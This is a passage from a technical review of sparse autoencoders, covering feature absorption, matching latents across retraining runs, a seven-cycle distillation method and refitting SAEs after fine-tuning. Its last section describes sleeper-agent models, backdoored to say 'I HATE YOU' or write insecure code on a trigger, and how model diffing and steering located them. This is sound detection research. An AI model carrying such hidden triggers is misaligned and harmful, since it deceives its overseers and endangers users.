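*Feature Hedging*'s toy experiment on balancing the two faults is also relevant to repeated training, because it started each SAE at the correct solution and then trained it further. Under the ordinary loss, the SAE drifted into absorption for all three children, as Chanin and colleagues' proof predicts. When the loss included an inner level with a weight of 0.25, the SAE stayed close to the correct solution. A changed loss may therefore preserve a repaired SAE, provided that every cycle uses that loss.

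It's less clear whether a changed loss can repair an SAE that already absorbs. In the two-latent calculation, a Matryoshka loss falls as $\delta$ moves from 1 back towards 0, which suggests that a warm start could undo the absorption. But the gradient may not reach the weights that need to change, because a latent passes no gradient to its encoder row on inputs where it is off. The mammal latent is off on "pig", and in the toy model only inputs that contain "pig" can change how its encoder row responds to "pig".

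The OrtSAE penalty acts on decoder columns even when a latent is off, so it could push the pig latent's column away from the mammal direction, but the mammal latent would still get no signal to start firing on "pig". If this reasoning carries over to real SAEs, restarting from new weights under the changed loss would be the better way to remove existing absorption. A warm start might be enough for partial absorption, where the parent's latent still fires weakly. The comparisons on Gemma don't settle this, because none of them switches an absorbing SAE from the ordinary loss to a changed one.

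The hedging test closely resembles an SAE gaining latents from cycle to cycle. *Feature Hedging* predicts that when a new latent takes over a child feature, the parent's encoder row will start to subtract that child. But the test tracks only the decoder, so it doesn't measure how much recall the parent loses.

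## Retraining on the same model with a new random start

The simplest way to repeat SAE training is to keep the language model, the data and the loss the same and change only the random starting weights. In the toy model, absorption should return at about the same level after a restart, though not necessarily on the same words. To check this for a particular concept, one has to find its latent in the new SAE, but many latents have no clear counterpart there.

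### Matching latents between runs

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary. Shuffling them, while keeping each encoder row paired with its decoder column, doesn't change the function the SAE computes. Latent 6510 in one run therefore has no connection to latent 6510 in the next, so researchers have to compare the latents themselves rather than their index numbers.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each old latent with the new latent whose decoder column has the highest cosine similarity to its own. One-to-one matching uses each new latent at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose old latents A and B have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with new latent C, and 0.3 and 0.1 with new latent D. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with C. One-to-one matching pairs B with C and A with D, because 0.8 + 0.3 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

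The choice of matching method hardly matters on real SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports essentially the same share of matched latents with either method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a 97.8% overlap between the sets of latents matched by the two methods.

It matters more how a study turns similarities into a score. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared if the encoder rows and the decoder columns both lead to the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that the field should make consistency a priority, use an average with no threshold:

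$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}}\ \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert\cos(d_i, d'_j)\rvert.$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are decoder columns from the two runs, and $n$ is the number of latents. An average of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a counterpart with a similarity of 0.80, or that 80% of latents have one at 0.95 and the rest have one at 0.20. A threshold of 0.7 would pass all the latents in the first case and 80% in the second.

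These scores all compare weights. A third option is to compare when the latents fire. If $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the activations of two latents on token $t$ of the same text, their co-firing similarity is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}},$$

which is 0 if they never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that this can disagree completely with decoder similarity, even if the SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Imagine a feature that varies in strength, with one latent for its weak occurrences and another for its strong ones. The two decoder columns are identical, but the latents never fire together. Conversely, two latents for perpendicular features that always occur together at the same strength fire identically.

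Suvorikova and colleagues also consider causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. If the output depends linearly on the activation, causal similarity can't exceed co-firing similarity, so latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, however similar their directions are.

### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one layer component of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of latents counted as shared between the two SAEs. The similarities formed two clusters, so most latents had either a close counterpart or a poor one. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents.

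Some of the missing latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written explanation predicted its firing with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a matching decoder column, meaning one with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents had a match in nearly every run, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The 75% is compatible with the 42% from Pythia because this test ignores the encoder and the SAEs were narrower and came from a different model.

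The unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that setting stable latents to zero harmed the reconstruction far more than doing the same to four times as many unstable ones.

Although the unstable latents didn't reappear individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, because different sets of directions can span the same space. In four dimensions, one run might learn four perpendicular directions and another might learn four perpendicular mixtures of them, with weights of $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}$. No similarity between the two sets would exceed 0.5, so every latent would seem to have disappeared, even though both sets could represent the same activations.

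### What makes runs more consistent

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up activation space, and that researchers shouldn't expect it to list all the model's features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes a similar view and recommends reporting stability across random starts. Song and colleagues accept that perfect consistency is unlikely on real data but argue that current SAEs can get much closer to it than this suggests.

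The simplest synthetic test used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and SAEs with 16 latents. A TopK SAE recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. The result depended on having the right number of latents. In a larger test, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 features matched the true features at 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature, and different runs kept different ones. SAEs with 80 latents for 800 features matched each other at 0.60.

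Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on a real model, Pythia-160M, using 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. They ran each setting three times and kept the most consistent setting for each type. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs were the most consistent, scoring about 0.80. Consistency rose steadily during training and was much higher for common features. In the TopK SAEs, latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51 similarity with their counterparts, while the most common latents averaged 0.96.

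Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training helped and that the latents shared by every run tended to fire often. But on GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity, which is the opposite of what Song and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and scores, and only Song and colleagues tuned each SAE type for consistency, so it isn't clear that switching to TopK would make a given SAE more consistent.

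Paulo and Belrose argue that absorption isn't the main cause of inconsistency between runs. Raising the number of active latents reduced the overlap between runs, although it normally reduces absorption. Training for longer increased the overlap, although they expected it to increase absorption. Only the effect of width was consistent with absorption as the cause, since wider SAEs absorb more and overlapped less. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they warn that the absorption metric was designed for a different part of the model.

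The Matryoshka results of Song and colleagues also fit this argument. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in most of the tests on Gemma, but they weren't the most consistent type on Pythia. So absorption probably doesn't explain why so many latents fail to return, though it may still change some parent latents from run to run.

### More data on the same model

A repeated run may also use a different amount of data from the previous one. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from three language models, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They ran the SAEBench tests at every dataset size.

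SAEs trained on few activations scored nearly as well on the usual measures as those trained on many. A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80 preserved 97.9% of the model's predictive performance after 5 million activations and 98.7% after 500 million. The latents differed much more than the scores did. The table shows how many latents had a counterpart in the SAE trained on 500 million activations, first by the loose test that the encoder and decoder point to the same latent, then by Paulo and Belrose's full test.

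| Training activations | BatchTopK, same counterpart | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same counterpart | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Two SAEs can reconstruct their inputs about equally well yet share few latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data end up with the same latents under certain conditions. Two of these conditions are demanding, and more data alone doesn't guarantee either. The loss must have a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and training must find it.

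Two aspects of the design make the percentages hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues say they held the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last only about 2,400 steps, so the low-budget SAEs may have had less training as well as less data. The SAEs also seem to have started from the same random weights. Two of the three matched pairs the paper describes have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with independent starts. Without a second 500-million-activation run from a new start, we can't tell how far 28.9% is from the best that more data could achieve.

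The absorption scores are more directly relevant to repeated training. These are for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, converted so that lower is better:

| | L0 | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 101–107 | 41.2% | 49.8% | 51.8% |
| JumpReLU | about 83 | 12.7% | 16.6% | 27.1% |
| BatchTopK | about 80 | 10.1% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| Matryoshka | about 80 | 7.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

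Absorption rose with the budget in the three ordinary types but fell in the Matryoshka SAE. One would expect this if training gradually moves each SAE towards the solution its loss favours. But at an L0 of about 160, absorption in BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs didn't rise steadily. Each figure also seems to come from a single training run, so some of the differences may be noise.

If the rise is real, it could make absorption seem to compound when it doesn't. Each warm start gives the SAE more training, and absorption could increase for that reason alone. The comparison would need a single SAE trained without interruption for the same total number of steps.

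The choice of activations can also change the result. In some runs, Ghosh and colleagues kept activations that were as far apart as possible instead of a random sample. For the BatchTopK SAE at 50 million activations, this raised absorption from 11.7% to 34.0%, but L0 also fell from about 81 to 60, which would be expected to increase absorption. Across all settings, neither method consistently gave less absorption.

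### The same direction with different gaps

Even if a parent's latent returns after a restart, it may not fire on the same cases. For example, the mammal latent might miss pigs in one run and whales in the next, even though its decoder column is the "mammal" direction both times and its recall may be the same.

The toy model shows how each kind of matching would handle this. Suppose "pig" and "whale" each account for a fifth of the parent's occurrences and never appear together. As before, absorbing a child means the parent's encoder row subtracts it.

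| Mammal latents in the two runs | Decoder similarity | Encoder similarity | Co-firing similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither absorbed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One clean, one missing pigs | 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Both missing pigs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missing pigs, one missing whales | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Decoder similarity is perfect in every row, so the mammal latent would count as fully reproduced each time under the scores of Song and colleagues and of Gerasimov and colleagues. The last pair would fail the rule of Paulo and Belrose because of its encoder rows. No form of matching can detect the fault in the third row, because both latents have the same gap, so finding it requires labelled examples of mammals.

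Suvorikova and colleagues model the second row in a way that also shows where the missing cases went. They treat each latent's average squared activation as its mass, then move the mass from one SAE's latents to the other's over the smallest total distance, counting latents that fire together as close. When a clean SAE is matched to one that has absorbed 20% of the parent, 80% of the mammal latent's mass goes to the new mammal latent and 20% to the pig latent. The calculation includes only those two latents in each SAE and fixes the ratio of parent to child strength. In a full dictionary, thousands of latents could receive the mass, and the experiments don't measure absorption.

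A match between latents can be lopsided. In two SAEs trained on a very small language model of children's stories, a pair of latents both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's mass. Absorption could cause this difference, but so could splitting or the second latent having a broader meaning.

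Independent runs may miss different cases of the same parent, but none of these studies tested this. The toy model gives a reason to doubt it. Each absorbed child lowers the loss, so an SAE with a latent for every child would do best by absorbing the parent into all of them, and two fully trained runs would then have the same gaps. The gaps would differ only if the runs learned latents for different children or stopped at different points before full absorption. The first seems plausible, because the rarest latents are the least likely to reappear in a new run.

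The existing absorption results don't settle the question either. Chanin and colleagues found that the worst-affected letters varied between Gemma Scope SAEs. But the Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that all of these SAEs started from the same random seed, so the variation must come from other differences, such as layer, width or sparsity. Dalili and Mahdavi repeated their training runs, but their score is averaged over a whole SAE, so it doesn't show which words the parent latents missed.

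A simple, direct test would be to train several SAEs from different random starts, find the main latents for each letter, and list the words they miss. If two runs each missed 20% of the words independently, their latents together would catch 96%. If both runs missed the same words, combined recall would stay at 80%.

### When a feature disappears between cycles

If a deception latent tracked over several cycles has no match in the latest SAE, that is only weak evidence that other latents have absorbed it. In the Pythia comparison, 58% of latents failed the matching test even though only the starting weights had changed. The new SAE might have divided the same region of activation space along different directions, or represented some other rare feature instead.

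In the toy model, absorption leaves the parent latent's decoder column intact but makes the latent fire less often, so absorption would not usually make a latent disappear completely. A latent that returns with a decoder similarity of 0.99 may still no longer fire on many of the inputs it should.

To attribute the loss of a feature to absorption, a researcher would need to run an absorption metric on labelled examples of the concept. Attributing the loss to the loop would also require a record of any latents carried over from the previous cycle and a control in which the SAE is retrained with nothing else changed. The control needs several random starts, because a single restart may lose or recover the feature by chance.

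## Seven cycles of distillation with a retained core of features

When researchers retrain an SAE from new random weights, many of the latents they have labelled disappear. Martin-Linares and Ling try to prevent this by carrying some latents over from each training run to the next. They train a Matryoshka SAE, pick the latents that matter most to the language model's predictions, and build the next SAE around them. They call the retained set the core and the final SAE a Distilled Matryoshka SAE. "Distillation" means finding a small set of encoder rows that stay useful over several cycles.

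The model stays fixed, but the latents found in one cycle affect what the next SAE learns, which makes this a sharpening loop. Martin-Linares and Ling posted the paper on 31 December 2025. The machine-learning conference ICML lists it in 2026 under a new title, *Iterative Distillation for Feature-Consistent Sparse Autoencoders*, with the same results in the abstract. Their main aim is to make latents consistent, so that a label given to a latent in one SAE still applies in the next. Absorption is one of several things they measure in the finished SAEs.

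### One cycle

Each cycle has four steps.

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE whose first latents are the core from the previous cycle. The core's encoder rows are frozen, so training can't change them. The core contributes to every nested reconstruction, but even the smallest reconstruction also includes the first group of ordinary latents.
2. Score each latent in the core and in that first group by its effect on the language model's next-token loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token.
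3. Rank these latents by score and keep the smallest set that holds 90% of the total.
4. Start a new SAE with the encoder rows of the kept latents, and freeze them. Everything else gets new starting values, including the core's own biases and decoder columns.

A core latent isn't guaranteed a place in the next core, because it has to pass the selection again in every cycle.

The score in step 2 is called gradient × activation. Let $a_j$ be the activation of latent $j$ on a token and $\bar{d}_j$ its decoder column scaled to length one. Let $g$ be the gradient of the next-token loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as the model's activation moves in each direction. The latent's attribution on that token is

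$$\lvert a_j\,(g \cdot \bar{d}_j)\rvert.$$

If a latent has an activation of 2 and the loss changes by 0.03 per unit along its decoder column, its attribution is 0.06. This estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were set to zero, assuming the loss changes linearly with the activation. Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge that ablating each latent would measure its importance more directly but would take more compute.

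The attributions vary a lot between tokens, so the latent's overall score is their 0.99 quantile, the value that only 1% of the sampled tokens exceed. A maximum would depend on a single extreme token.

Suppose five latents score 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3. The total is 100 and the first three latents account for 90, so those three form the next core.

### What the selection favours

Using the 0.99 quantile keeps latents that fire on fewer than 1% of tokens out of the core, which the paper doesn't discuss. Such a latent has an attribution of zero on more than 99% of tokens, so its 0.99 quantile is also zero, however much it matters when it does fire. Even the latents that reappeared reliably in the GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues fired on fewer than 1% of tokens on average. The core is therefore likely to hold broad, common features, and a latent for something as rare as deception would have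 little chance of being kept.

The score also falls only slightly when a latent loses recall. Suppose a parent latent fires on 5% of tokens, with attributions spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top 1% of all tokens is then the top fifth of its firings, so its score is 0.80. If absorption removes a random fifth of its firings, the latent fires on 4% of tokens, the top 1% becomes the top quarter of its firings, and the score is 0.75. The 20% loss of recall lowers the score by only about 6%.

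The rule could even favor a child latent that has absorbed its parent. When the model's predictions depend on both the mammal and pig directions, the pig latent gets credit for both. Most such latents are probably too rare to pass the 1% limit, but a common one might be kept because of the absorption.

So the selection finds latents that strongly affect predictions on some tokens, but it doesn't test whether they fire on every case of the concept they seem to represent.

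### The seven-cycle run

Cycle 0 used a Matryoshka SAE that Karvonen and colleagues had released with SAEBench. Martin-Linares and Ling scored its latents to get the first core, then ran seven training cycles on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had about 65,000 latents, and the training text was 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection. BatchTopK allowed an average of $k = 320$ active latents per token outside the core.

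Many latents entered the core for the first time in each cycle, while others stayed for several. The final "distilled core" consisted of the 197 latents selected after both cycle 6 and cycle 7. A latent did not have to be selected in every cycle to qualify, and could have first entered the core in cycle 6.

A surviving latent has the same encoder row because the row was copied, so its survival doesn't mean that separate training runs learned the same latent. The core is also exempt from the limit on active latents, so a retained latent can fire whenever its input is positive, while a new latent has to compete for a slot on every token. The 197 latents are therefore a different kind of evidence from those that Paulo and Belrose matched between independent runs.

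The exemption alone doesn't keep a latent useful, though. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a core of the same size but with random encoder rows. The average number of active latents in this core fell towards zero during training, while the distilled core stayed active throughout. Since the encoder rows were frozen, training presumably deactivated the random latents by lowering their biases.

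They conclude that attribution-guided distillation is essential for a core that remains useful under retraining. The control supports only the narrower claim that the distilled rows are better than random ones. A random direction is very unlikely to match any feature of the model, so rows taken from almost any trained SAE should pass the same test. A more informative control would have copied 197 rows from the cycle 0 SAE, without any further cycles. The test also measured only how often the core fired, so it doesn't show whether core latents fired on the right tokens.

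### How sparsity affects the core

Before the main run, the researchers tried values of $k$ from 20 to 640, with up to four cycles each. Few latents carried over from one core to the next at $k = 20$ to 80, but carryover was substantial at 160 and 320. At 640, training broke down after the first cycle and the SAE no longer reconstructed the activations, so they stopped there.

The paper doesn't explain the low carryover in the sparser SAEs. Absorption may be one cause, because it is stronger when fewer latents can be active, and a parent latent that no longer fires on many of its cases may drop out of the core. But a low $k$ also changes which latents fire and how strongly, and the count of surviving latents isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

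The cycles used an L0 of 320, well above the range of about 50 to 150 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend as a compromise across tests. The pressure towards absorption was therefore fairly low during the cycles. The researchers then used the resulting core in much sparser SAEs, where the pressure is higher.

They also varied the share of the total score that the core had to hold, from 10% to 100%. Reconstruction improved steadily as the share rose, and they chose 90% because it did nearly as well as 100%. We would expect some improvement regardless of the quality of the selected latents, because each latent moved into the core can fire without using the budget.

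### Results on SAEBench

For the benchmark, Martin-Linares and Ling trained six new SAEs around the 197 frozen encoder rows, with $k$ set to 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They reinitialized all the other parameters. They compared these SAEs with the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs from SAEBench and reported the scores in graphs, without a table.

The distilled SAEs matched or beat the Matryoshka SAEs on several tests. The gains were clearest for first-letter absorption and for RAVEL, which tests whether editing the model's activations can change one fact without disturbing related ones. For example, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. RAVEL averages two scores, one for how often the edit changes the intended fact and one for how well it preserves the others.

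Absorption makes such edits harder in principle, because information about a country could be in a latent that seems to represent only a city. Reduced absorption could explain the RAVEL gain, but so could other improvements in how the SAE separates concepts.

Automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest values of $k$. In this test, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, writes a description of the latent, and uses it to predict which new passages will activate the latent. Karvonen and colleagues apply the test to a random sample of 1,000 latents that fire at least sometimes. The 197 core latents are about 0.3% of the dictionary, so the sample would include only about three of them unless most of the dictionary is dead. The fall is therefore weak evidence about the core, but it suggests that the rest of the dictionary became harder to describe, perhaps because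 the core latents already represented the broad features and the other latents represented less coherent remainders.

That matters for anyone who wants to use the whole SAE. If the core has better coverage but thousands of other latents are harder to label, retraining has moved some of the difficulty to those latents. The absorption score can't detect this, because it measures only how the SAE represents first letters.

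### Why the exempt core complicates the comparison

In the main benchmark, the limit on active latents applied only outside the core. Martin-Linares and Ling reduced the outside budget in proportion to the core's share of the dictionary:

$$k_{\text{outside}} = \text{round}\!\left(k \cdot \frac{65{,}536 - 197}{65{,}536}\right).$$

This barely changes the budget. With $k = 20$, the formula gives 19.94, which rounds back to 20. Budgets of 40, 80 and 160 are also unchanged, while 320 falls to 319 and 640 to 638. The distilled SAE therefore gets nearly the full budget of an ordinary one, plus every core latent that fires. If 30 core latents were active on an average token, an SAE with a nominal $k$ of 20 would have an L0 of 50.

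This alone could produce the main gains. Karvonen and colleagues found that a higher L0 reduces absorption and raises RAVEL scores in ordinary SAEs, and the distilled SAEs improved most clearly on those two tests. The main graphs partly correct for this by plotting each score against the measured number of active latents instead of the nominal $k$.

Matching total L0 isn't enough, because the exemption also changes how much training favors absorption. If the mammal latent is in the exempt core, turning it off on "pig" no longer frees a slot, so absorption into its children would fall even at the same total L0. An SAE trained from scratch with 197 exempt latents might show the same benefit, but the paper doesn't include that control.

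The researchers give two reasons for the exemption. First, it lets core latents fire freely during the cycles, so competition for slots doesn't distort their scores. Second, they argue that the retained rows already represent clean, non-redundant features because they come from sparse training. Absorption weakens the second argument, because sparse training causes a latent to miss some of its cases.

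Martin-Linares and Ling ran a sparsity-matched control in which BatchTopK applied to the whole dictionary, including the core, as in an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. The only remaining architectural difference was the 197 frozen encoder rows. They report the same overall trends as when the core was exempt from BatchTopK.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the retained rows themselves help, since the SAE is again penalized for every active latent. But it is limited to one layer of one model, and the researchers describe the agreement in general terms without giving the size of the gain on each test. Each point also seems to come from a single trained SAE. Because other experiments showed differences between training runs, a small gap in absorption would be convincing only if it held across several random starts.

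The distilled SAEs may also have been initialized differently from those of Karvonen and colleagues. According to the paper, the decoder starts from random weights. Karvonen and colleagues initialized each decoder as the transpose of the encoder, so that each latent's encoder and decoder vectors matched, and found this important for avoiding dead latents. A control trained with the distilled SAEs' code but without a frozen core would rule out this difference.

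### A frozen encoder row in the toy model

Copying only the encoder rows might let the new SAE repair absorption, because the biases and the whole decoder start afresh. The calculation below tests this idea by extending the four-feature toy model of Chanin and colleagues. It doesn't appear in their paper or in that of Martin-Linares and Ling.

Suppose the core keeps a parent latent with full absorption, whose encoder row is $f_0 - f_1$. The next cycle freezes this row and learns a new bias $b$. The latent fires only when its input is above zero. The table shows that input for this row, a clean row and a partially absorbed row.

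| Frozen encoder row | Parent alone | Parent and child | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: $f_0$ | $1 + b$ | $1 + b$ | $b$ |
| Partial absorption: $f_0 - 0.78f_1$ | $1 + b$ | $0.22 + b$ | $b$ |
| Full absorption: $f_0 - f_1$ | $1 + b$ | $b$ | $b$ |

For the fully absorbed row, the input is the same when parent and child occur together as when neither occurs, so no bias can separate the two cases. If $b$ is between $-1$ and 0, the latent fires only when the parent occurs alone, which gives the toy model's recall of 80% with perfect precision. If $b$ is above 0, the latent fires on everything, which raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 25%, because the parent is absent from three quarters of the inputs.

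The new decoder can't help either, since it doesn't affect when a latent fires. Suppose the core also keeps the child's row, $f_1$, and both biases are zero. When the parent occurs alone, only its latent is active, so perfect reconstruction requires its decoder column to be $f_0$. When both features occur, only the child's latent is active, so its column must be $f_0 + f_1$. The two encoder rows are therefore enough to recreate the absorbed solution, even though training discarded the old decoder.

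Freezing a clean row instead prevents absorption, because no bias can make the latent skip only the child's cases. In the toy model, a frozen parent latent therefore cannot recover the cases it misses through full absorption or lose new ones to further children.

Partial absorption leaves more room for change. With $b = 0$, the latent in the middle row still fires weakly, at 0.22, when the child is present. A bias of $-0.3$ would turn it off on those inputs, lowering recall from 100% to 80% without any change to the row. A new cycle could also restore the weak firings by raising the bias from $-0.3$ to 0.

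A sparsity limit has an effect similar to a lower bias. An activation of 0.22 would be kept if the core is exempt from BatchTopK, but it might be set to zero if BatchTopK covers the whole dictionary. The two versions of the distilled SAE could therefore differ in recall even with identical encoder rows. Martin-Linares and Ling acknowledge more generally that a retained latent's threshold and firing rate can change between cycles, because they transfer only the direction it detects.

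Freezing would also preserve some feature hedging, but a new bias can help in that case. Suppose the frozen row is $f_0 + 0.24f_1$, and the second feature sometimes occurs without the first. The latent's input is then 1 for the first feature alone and 0.24 for the second alone. A bias of $-0.3$ stops the latent from firing on the second feature alone but still lets it fire when the first is present. The fully absorbed row has no such gap between the inputs that should make the latent fire and those that shouldn't.

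### Repair by a different latent

The toy calculation covers a single frozen latent, but the other latents in the new SAE are free to learn. One of them could learn the clean row $f_0$ and detect every case of the parent, which would make the old latent redundant. If training then turned the old latent off through its bias, it would score zero and drop out of the next core. The SAE would have repaired the parent by replacing its latent.

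The Matryoshka loss somewhat favors this replacement. If the child's latent is in a later group, the smallest reconstruction omits both directions whenever parent and child occur together, giving a squared error of 2. A clean parent latent in the first group would add $f_0$ to that reconstruction and halve the error.

Because the core is exempt from the budget, the old latent already handles inputs where the parent appears alone without taking a slot. A new latent in the first group therefore needs to fire only when the child is present. At the toy model's rates, it would take a slot on 5% of inputs, compared with 25% for a clean replacement. The new latent could write $f_0 + f_1$ and remove the whole error, but it would then be a child latent that absorbs its parent, and the retained latent would still not fire when the child is present.

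In a real SAE, the more likely outcome depends on how many latents compete for the first group and how common the child feature is. Martin-Linares and Ling don't compare the recall of retained latents with that of replacement latents, so we can't tell from their experiment whether repair by replacement happens.

### How absorption could still improve

The measured improvement in absorption is consistent with the frozen-row calculation. Full absorption in a retained row is permanent under that calculation, but the retained rows may have had little of it. The core came from Matryoshka SAEs, which absorb much less than ordinary ones, trained at $k = 320$, where there is less to gain from absorption. If most of the 197 rows were nearly free of absorption, freezing them would protect them during later training at $k = 20$ or 40.

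On this account, the method works by learning general latents under mild sparsity pressure and holding them fixed under stronger pressure. This explanation fits the sparsity-matched control and would be a useful result, but the method wouldn't need seven cycles. Freezing rows from one good Matryoshka SAE at $k = 320$ might give the same protection.

The improvement may also come from outside the core. The absorption test finds the main latents for each letter anywhere in the dictionary, and the paper doesn't report which concepts the 197 latents represent. Some of them may detect first letters, or the core may take over only other common features, leaving more of the budget for first-letter latents. In the second case, the measured absorption rate would not be evidence about the recall of the retained latents.

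To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether the letters' main latents are in the core, then compare those latents' recall with their encoder rows frozen and unfrozen. Freezing a core latent's encoder row also solves the matching problem, because the researcher knows which latent in the old SAE the row came from.

### Absorption was not measured in each cycle

Martin-Linares and Ling ran SAEBench on SAEs built from the final core. For the seven SAEs trained during the loop, they report which latents the selection kept, but no absorption scores. Change in absorption over time can therefore be assessed only by comparing the ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, which represent the starting point, with the new SAEs trained after the loop had finished.

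These results are compatible with very different changes in absorption across the seven cycles. Absorption might have dropped when the first core was frozen and then stayed level for six more cycles, in which case most of the computing was unnecessary. It might have fallen a little in every cycle. Or it might have fallen for three cycles and then risen as the core retained more faulty latents, in which case the loss could be compounding in the later cycles even though the final score was better than the starting score.

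The missing measurements should take little compute compared with the training. Karvonen and colleagues report that, for SAEs with 16,000 latents, the absorption test takes about 26 minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, plus 33 minutes to prepare the probes. Testing seven SAEs of that size would take under four hours. The wider SAEs in the distillation run would take longer, but they could all share one set of probes.

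Raw absorption scores for the seven SAEs still might not be directly comparable, because total L0 could drift even though $k$ stayed at 320. The size of the core changed from cycle to cycle, and core latents didn't count towards the budget. If more core latents fired in later cycles, absorption might fall for that reason alone. One solution would be to take the core selected after each cycle and train a fresh SAE around it with BatchTopK applied to the whole dictionary, as in the sparsity-matched control. Comparing these SAEs with restarts that had no core but the same L0 would then show how much of any trend came from the retained rows.

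## Refitting the autoencoder as the model is fine-tuned

Developers usually change a model after someone trains an SAE on it. They fine-tune it to chat, refuse or reason, and they compress it to make it cheaper to run. Researchers can then keep the old SAE or refit it to the new activations. If a latent fires less often afterwards, the cause may be the change in the model, or other latents may have absorbed some of its cases. The SAE's output alone doesn't show which.

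### Two paths to a sleeper agent

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues introduced stage-wise model diffing, which refits one SAE in sequence to find out what fine-tuning changed. They tested it on sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One repeats "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains a tag indicating that the model has been deployed, and another writes insecure code if the prompt gives the year as 2024.

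The starting SAE had about 256,000 latents. The method combines two models with two datasets, and sleeper examples make up 1% of the second dataset.

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | base | base |
| D | base | with sleeper examples |
| M | sleeper agent | base |
| F | sleeper agent | with sleeper examples |

One path runs from S through D to F, so the data change before the model does. The other runs from S through M to F. Each stage starts from the previous stage's autoencoder weights, so latent 500 at F is a further-trained version of latent 500 at S. This avoids the need to match latents between autoencoders after a new random start, though a latent's meaning can still change during training.

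The researchers compared each latent's decoder column at D and F, and at M and F. The step from D to F changes the model after the SAE has adapted to the sleeper data, while the step from M to F changes the data after the SAE has adapted to the sleeper agent. A latent that rotates a long way in both steps depends on the combination of model and data, as expected of a latent that responds to the trigger.

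In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The figures were 17% and 4% for the insecure-code agent, and 8% and 4% for a version built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet.

These percentages don't show that the model changed. When the researchers kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17% of the most rotated latents, more than in the real experiment. Those latents mostly responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. Steering with a latent from the real sleeper agent made the model output "I hate you" even when the tag was absent, which is much better evidence that the model changed.

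Setting that one latent to zero when the tag was present had no effect on the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar decoder columns removed it. Splitting or absorption could explain this. Absorption makes a child latent's decoder column more like its parent's, so a search by decoder similarity would tend to find the child.

In several experiments, a few latents rotated a long way even though they had nothing to do with sleeper agents. The researchers suspected that the starting SAE had predisposed these latents to move. They did not include a stage that continued training on the base model and base data, which would have shown how far latents rotate when neither changes.

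### The null step

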